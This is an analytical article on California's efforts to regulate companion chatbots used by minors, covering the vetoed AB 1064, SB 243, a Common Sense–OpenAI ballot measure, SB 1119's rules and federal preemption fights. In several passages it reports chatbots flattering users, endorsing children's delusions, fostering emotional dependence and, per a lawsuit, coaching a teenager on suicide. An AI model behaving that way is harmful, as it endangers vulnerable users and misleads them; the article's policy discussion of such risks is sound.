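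The clause on factual accuracy was the easiest to mock. The industry coalition asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. Critics told Axios that companies and regulators would have to decide what is true. In *Governor's Veto* (2025), the California Legislature's staff described the clause as a rule against "excessive sycophancy", meaning a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. That is a sensible target, because chatbots that endorse a child's delusions are dangerous, but the word "excessive" was not in the bill. Read literally, the clause would apply even to a kind answer about Santa, since that answer puts a child's belief ahead of the facts.

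CCIA warned that lawyers would stretch vague language in private suits, and TechNet complained that SB 243 would expose companies to claims over a missed three-hour reminder. Both bills limited this risk by requiring an injury. Newsom signed SB 243 with its private right of action intact, so he evidently accepted such suits in principle.

The coalition also argued that AB 1064 would violate minors' First Amendment right to receive information, citing the Supreme Court's 2011 decision against California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Assembly privacy committee had answered an earlier version of this argument in April. It said the bill regulated chatbots that were harmful by definition, without regard to content, much as the state regulates unlicensed therapy. That reply fits the April text better than the final one, which listed things a chatbot could not encourage. SB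 243 has a similar weakness. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed it partly because a rule about suicide and self-harm depends on what is said, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

### Would AB 1064 have been a "total ban"?

In his veto message, Newsom adopted the industry's main argument. He supported the bill's aim but said its restrictions were so broad that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He argued that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely, and that the state can't teach them by taking it away. He promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026. The result was SB 1119, part of the package that Lecher (2026) covers in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

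According to the legislature's analysis, the bill's definition "embraces general-purpose chatbots" that simulate a lasting relationship. The analysis gives the example of the version of ChatGPT that a lawsuit accuses of coaching 16-year-old Adam Raine on how to kill himself.

The phrase "not foreseeably capable" is the harder problem, because it sets no acceptable failure rate and the bill gave no defense to a company that had taken reasonable care. SB 243, by contrast, requires "reasonable measures" against sexual content. A language model can produce a very wide range of replies, and its developer can foresee that a persistent teenager will sometimes get a bad one. Common Sense's own tests had shown that this happens. The Youth AI Safety Institute's 95% standard for recognizing a crisis measures something different, but it allows one miss in twenty, so even professional chatbot testers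 don't expect perfection.

Common Sense read the bill less strictly, writing in its fact sheet that operators could not offer companions to minors "unless they have guardrails to protect against harm". A judge might have agreed, treating a harm as foreseeable only if the company had failed to guard against it. But companies facing penalties of $25,000 per violation and possible punitive damages could not have counted on that. Many would probably have blocked minors from open-ended chat, as Character.AI did the next month.

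A chatbot counted as a companion only if it met all three parts of the definition, so companies could also have given minors a version that did not remember them or did not ask unprompted questions about their emotions. Such a chatbot could still have explained algebra. Newsom was right that the bill threatened minors' access to ChatGPT in the form they were using, but "total ban" overstates the bill's effect. Replacing "not foreseeably capable" with a duty to take reasonable measures would have addressed much of his objection.

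### Weiss's response and the lobbying

Weiss told Axios that Common Sense needed to understand the governor's concerns better because "the bill placed very strict limits". He probably meant that the bill was limited to a short list of serious harms, which is also how Bauer-Kahan defended it. He could also have meant that it placed strict limits on chatbots, but that was Newsom's complaint.

Weiss was clearer in StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. He said that if a companion chatbot promoted self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or illegal activities, the company could not distribute it to children. He called this "extremely reasonable", and it is, but it is a more modest rule than the one Newsom had vetoed, which covered any companion that could foreseeably promote such things.

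Weiss also said that SB 243 "doesn't prevent that from happening". This is true of disordered eating and illegal activities, which the law does not mention, but less true of suicide and self-harm. Operators must have a protocol for preventing such content, although the law lets them design it themselves.

Weiss said Newsom had been under "tremendous pressure from the tech lobby". Steyer used almost the same words in Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), where the organization also blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" without giving a figure or source.

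Lima-Strong found smaller sums in state filings. In the first half of 2025, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying the legislature. CCIA reported $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. Common Sense reported more than $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. The four industry groups outspent the two advocacy groups by about five to one, but all six were also lobbying on other bills, so the totals don't show how much was spent on AB 1064. Lima-Strong also found in Meta's advertising records that the American Innovators Network had spent more than $50,000 on digital ads over three months, though only some were about AB 1064. TechNet had spent about $10,000 on ads against the bill.

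These figures don't disprove the multimillion-dollar claim, because they leave out what individual companies spent and stop in June, before the busiest months. Bauer-Kahan said she had never seen an opponent hire new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked the governor for his veto. Newsom's reasons resembled the industry's, which could equally mean that lobbyists had persuaded him or that they had pressured him. The lobbyists had a reasonable argument about the bill's wording.

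AB 1064 also had support in government. Attorney General Bonta backed it, and Newsom's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, had called for regulation at an event hosted by Common Sense and Tech Oversight. The final votes were 31–6 in the Senate and 60–8 in the Assembly, more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Legislators did not override Newsom's veto, which came off their agenda on January 22, 2026.

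## The ballot measure, the 2026 law and the dispute over federal preemption

After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot initiative that fall, the California Kids AI Safety Act, with provisions similar to those of the vetoed bill. In California, a group can put a proposed law on the ballot by collecting enough signatures, so an initiative would avoid another fight in the legislature and a second veto.

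### From rival measures to a joint one

OpenAI responded in December 2025 with its own initiative, which, according to CalMatters, mirrored SB 243, the law Newsom had already signed. Each measure provided that whichever got more "yes" votes would win. Critics called OpenAI's move manipulative and said it was designed to thwart stronger protections. It could well have had that effect, because voters who wanted safer chatbots would have seen two measures that promised them, and the milder one could have canceled the stricter one.

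On January 9, 2026, the two sides announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text and welcomed OpenAI's "full support". Companies would have had to:

- estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to anyone under 18
- guard against content promoting self-harm, eating disorders, violence or explicit sex
- keep chatbots from simulating romance with children, fostering emotional dependence or claiming to be sentient
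- give parents controls, and alert them if a child showed signs of self-harm
- stop advertising aimed at children, and get a parent's consent before selling or sharing their data
- assess risks every year and submit to independent audits

The attorney general would have enforced these rules through investigations and financial penalties. The announcement did not mention a right for families to sue.

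Common Sense lost two parts of its original measure in the merger. One was a ban on student smartphones in schools. The other, which followed AB 1064's approach, would have kept minors from using any chatbot capable of erotic or sexually explicit talk. The joint measure required safeguards instead.

KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* pointed out that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064 only months earlier. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust mattered for the "societal license to be able to operate". OpenAI was also facing several lawsuits over suicides and delusions that plaintiffs blamed on ChatGPT. Steyer cited polling that showed broad support among California voters for stronger protections. He also had reason to fear an expensive campaign, though he did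 not say that he did, because companies such as Uber and DoorDash had spent $200 million on a successful initiative about gig work in 2020.

### Why other child-safety groups objected

Two groups that had sponsored earlier AI laws, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, sent lawmakers a letter opposing the joint measure. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* quotes their main complaints. They said the measure's protections, defined around "severe harms", left out emotional distress caused by companion chatbots. They also thought it would exempt AI companies from existing California consumer protections.

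John Bennett, who directs CITED, objected to the process too, because Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates who had been lobbying alongside Common Sense. He also thought the tactics were backwards. Advocates usually start with a very strong proposal and use it to bargain in the legislature, but Common Sense had made its concessions first.

The critics' most persuasive argument was that the measure would be hard to change. Padilla called the merger a significant breakthrough, but he opposed writing chatbot rules into the state constitution, where lawmakers could not easily update them. The sponsors may have dropped the constitutional amendment. CalMatters reported in January that they needed 874,641 signatures, the threshold for an amendment, while LAist later gave 546,651, the threshold for an ordinary statute. Even so, Bennett said, later changes would have needed a two-thirds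 vote of the legislature. That is a serious drawback for rules on a technology that changes every few months.

Steyer defended the measure mostly on strategic grounds, telling KQED that he was interested in any combination of strategies that got protections into law. In its reply to the letter, Common Sense said the measure would be the country's strongest youth AI law "whether it's passed by the voters or the legislature". The reply suggested that the ballot measure was partly a way to pressure lawmakers, but it did not answer the complaints.

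Common Sense and OpenAI then halted the effort. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) analysis mentions the criticism just before the halt, but doesn't say that the criticism caused it. The sponsors had probably stopped by mid-April, when an industry coalition's letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), described what the initiatives "would have" done. The coalition agreed with the child-safety groups on one point, that the issue belonged in the legislature.

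### How SB 1119 passed

Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill, AB 2023, by Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan, built on the initiative's framework. Padilla was both author and sponsor of SB 1119, so Common Sense did not have the formal role it had with AB 1064.

Both industry groups and child advocates opposed the March 25 version of the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) analysis lists the Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and the Children's Advocacy Institute, a legal center at the University of San Diego, as opponents. By July the institute supported the bill on the condition that lawmakers strengthen it. CITED and Mothers Against Media Addiction supported it, as did Encode, an AI advocacy group that also wanted it stronger. The Chamber's coalition called it "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless Padilla made its requirements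 less prescriptive. The American Innovators Network said it would cost startups too much.

The Assembly privacy committee passed AB 2023 by 13 votes to 2. Wicks and Bauer-Kahan joined as coauthors of SB 1119, the bill that became the new chatbot law. The Senate approved the final text 39–0 on August 31, and Newsom signed it on September 10.

Lawmakers made several concessions over the summer. They dropped the June version's requirement for annual audits, researchers' access to audit data, and punitive damages. The final version requires "reasonable measures" to prevent harmful replies, whereas the committee's summary of the June text referred to measures that prevent them. Lawmakers also made one rule stricter by turning off push notifications to children by default at all hours instead of only at certain times.

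### What SB 1119 requires

The law is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. It uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, and its duties take effect in stages, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Operators must determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child; SB 243's extra duties toward known minors end |
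| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, default limits, parental controls, crisis protocols, and rules on chatbot behavior, advertising and data begin |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general's public complaint system, and for operators' first tests of whether families can find and use the safety features |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the first independent audits of existing chatbots |
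| January 1, 2032 | Audits extend to operators with revenue under $500 million |

In the six months between the first two dates, neither law will require operators to give known minors break reminders or to take measures against sexual content, though another law might. SB 243's suicide protocol will remain in force for users of all ages.

Operators must determine a user's age from the age bracket that the user's device or app store supplies under AB 1043. If that doesn't work, they rely on the age determination made under the addictive-feeds law. An operator that prefers not to check ages can give all users the protections for children, but it can lift the default limits only for someone it actually knows to be an adult. SB 1119 will require a company to be more careful when it doesn't know a user's age, whereas SB 243 spared it most duties to minors in that case.

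Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risk of physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children, as well as privacy violations and discrimination. It must describe its tests and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

By default, a child can chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day in total across all of a company's companion chatbots. The chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation to the next, though users aged 16 and 17 can return to saved chats if the company does not use those chats to build a lasting profile. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Parents can also block access for a child under 16.

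If a child talks about suicide or self-harm, the operator must provide a clear referral to a crisis service. If the threat is credible and imminent, the operator can either notify a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must not notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. Lecher reported that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text lets them use the crisis line instead. This choice protects children who have reason to fear their parents, but it also allows a company never to notify a parent in an emergency. Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

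Operators cannot sell personal information from a child's chats or use it to target advertising. They can still show labeled advertisements based on the child's age, general location, device and interests expressed during the session.

Auditors must be independent, and larger operators must be audited every two years. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report only "for cause", while the public sees a shorter summary. Parents will therefore depend heavily on regulators to notice when a company's safeguards fail.

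Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue for damages, but only over violations of the rules on the crisis protocol, the safeguards and default settings, the AI notices or the chatbot's behavior. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Families can't use this law to sue over a poor risk assessment or a missing audit.

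### What came back from AB 1064

The 2026 law restored most of AB 1064's list of harms. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging a child to self-harm, use drugs or alcohol, develop disordered eating or hurt others. They must do the same to stop chatbots from providing unlicensed therapy or discouraging a child from seeking help. The law clearly covers a chatbot that recommends skipping meals to a teenager, while it was doubtful that SB 243 did.

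SB 1119 drops AB 1064's outright ban on companions foreseeably capable of these harms and lets children use them if the company takes reasonable precautions. That answers Newsom's objection about a total ban, but some operators may still prefer to exclude minors because doing so frees them from most of the law's duties.

Other parts returned in a different form. The disputed clause about factual accuracy became a rule against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", which is easier to apply and doesn't stop a chatbot from going along with a child's belief in Santa. The ban on erotic interactions became a narrower rule about obscene matter and sexual abuse material, together with a rule against expressing romantic interest in the child. The rule against encouraging a child to break the law now applies only when someone would be hurt, and punitive damages have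 been removed.

SB 1119 also brought back ideas that Bauer-Kahan had cut from AB 1064 before the veto, notably audits and concern about children's emotional attachment to chatbots. The ballot measure had included both. Under SB 1119, a chatbot must not encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support, or claim to understand the child because of a special relationship.

Bennett's criticism of the ballot measure was sound, but events partly supported Steyer's strategy. The initiative gave lawmakers a framework that OpenAI had already accepted, and they then fixed several of its reported weaknesses. SB 1119 lets harmed children sue, recognizes serious emotional harm and leaves other legal remedies in place.

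OpenAI said the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". That continued access explains much of its change of mind since 2025. The company had fought a bill that threatened its access to teenagers, then supported one that regulated how it served them. Its support shows that a large developer thinks it can accept the rules, including some exposure to lawsuits, but not that the rules are weak or that they will work. OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit over Raine's death, which gave it obvious reasons not to oppose a law named after him.

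### The federal threat to state laws

Congress could preempt state AI laws without replacing them. A single clause could void SB 1119 and chatbot laws in other states.

House Republicans tried something similar in May 2025. Their budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal chatbot rules in exchange. Seventy-seven groups opposed the moratorium in a letter, and Common Sense cited its own polling against it. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then discussed a five-year version that would have exempted child-safety laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Companies could have used that condition to challenge almost any law with real costs. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

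The Senate was less united than the margin of its vote to remove the moratorium suggests. Cruz voted for removal once the moratorium had clearly failed, and in 2026 he was negotiating a national AI bill.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome state AI laws but leave states free to enforce generally applicable laws that protect children. A general ban on child sexual abuse material would qualify for that exemption, but SB 1119 might not because it is written specifically for chatbots.

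Several proposals followed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers one by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal in which Congress would block state AI laws and, in return, pass federal age verification, the NO FAKES Act and the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). KOSA would legally require social media platforms to take care not to harm minors. The deal would have given child-safety groups federal protections they had sought for years, but it would also have blocked the kind of state legislation that had brought them most of their victories.

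The House took a different approach with the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety and privacy. Weiss issued Common Sense's statement on an early version on March 4. He thanked Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, for his work and credited the committee with "some improvements" to KOSA, but he did not endorse the package (Common Sense Media, 2026). None of the coverage cited here quotes Weiss on the ballot measure, SB 1119 or the preemption of state AI laws. Steyer defended the ballot measure and wrote the organization's 2025 op-ed in The Hill.

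Guthrie and the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a revised KIDS Act in June, and the House passed it later that month. It sets national minimum standards, lets states adopt stronger ones and leaves out preemption of state AI laws, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*. The law firm Pillsbury likewise reads it as overriding only state laws that conflict with it and preserving those that protect children more.

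Senator Maria Cantwell said the bill's language would have prevented landmark cases against social media companies in California, and Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted no preemption at all. Pallone replied that the bill was written with the "explicit intent" of protecting stronger state laws, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Both sides may be right about their own concerns, since a bill can preserve state statutes and still make some lawsuits harder. A competing Senate measure was another obstacle, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

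In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe AI models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two weeks later, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat he was working with, said the Senate's bipartisan AI safety talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

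By early December Congress had not passed a general law preempting state AI laws, so SB 1119 was still due to take effect. No federal statute guarantees that a future preemption law would exempt child-safety laws. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

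### A patchwork or a floor

Supporters of preemption complain that companies must follow a "patchwork" of different state rules. This is a real burden, especially for small companies, because a developer may have to build separate age checks, time limits and crisis procedures for different states. The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026) warns that such differences threaten to slow AI development. But the conservative outlet rejects broad preemption. It prefers overriding only state laws that directly interfere with federal law and letting states deal with problems Congress has not yet addressed.

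Advocates of a federal floor want Congress to set minimum protections that states can exceed. A floor gives children in every state some protection, but it can't also give companies uniform rules while leaving states free to go further. Pillsbury warns readers not to expect a single national standard from the KIDS Act.

For chatbots and children, the case for a federal minimum that states can exceed is currently stronger than the case for a national limit on how strict state rules can be. Companies can comply with many of the rules at once, because meeting the strictest time limit or advertising rule also satisfies the looser ones. Nobody yet knows whether two hours a day is the right limit, or whether alerting parents prevents more harm than it causes. Different state rules could help answer those questions, while a national limit would restrict what states can try before there was much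 evidence. The case for uniform rules would be stronger if Congress offered protections comparable to California's. The 2025 moratorium did not offer them.
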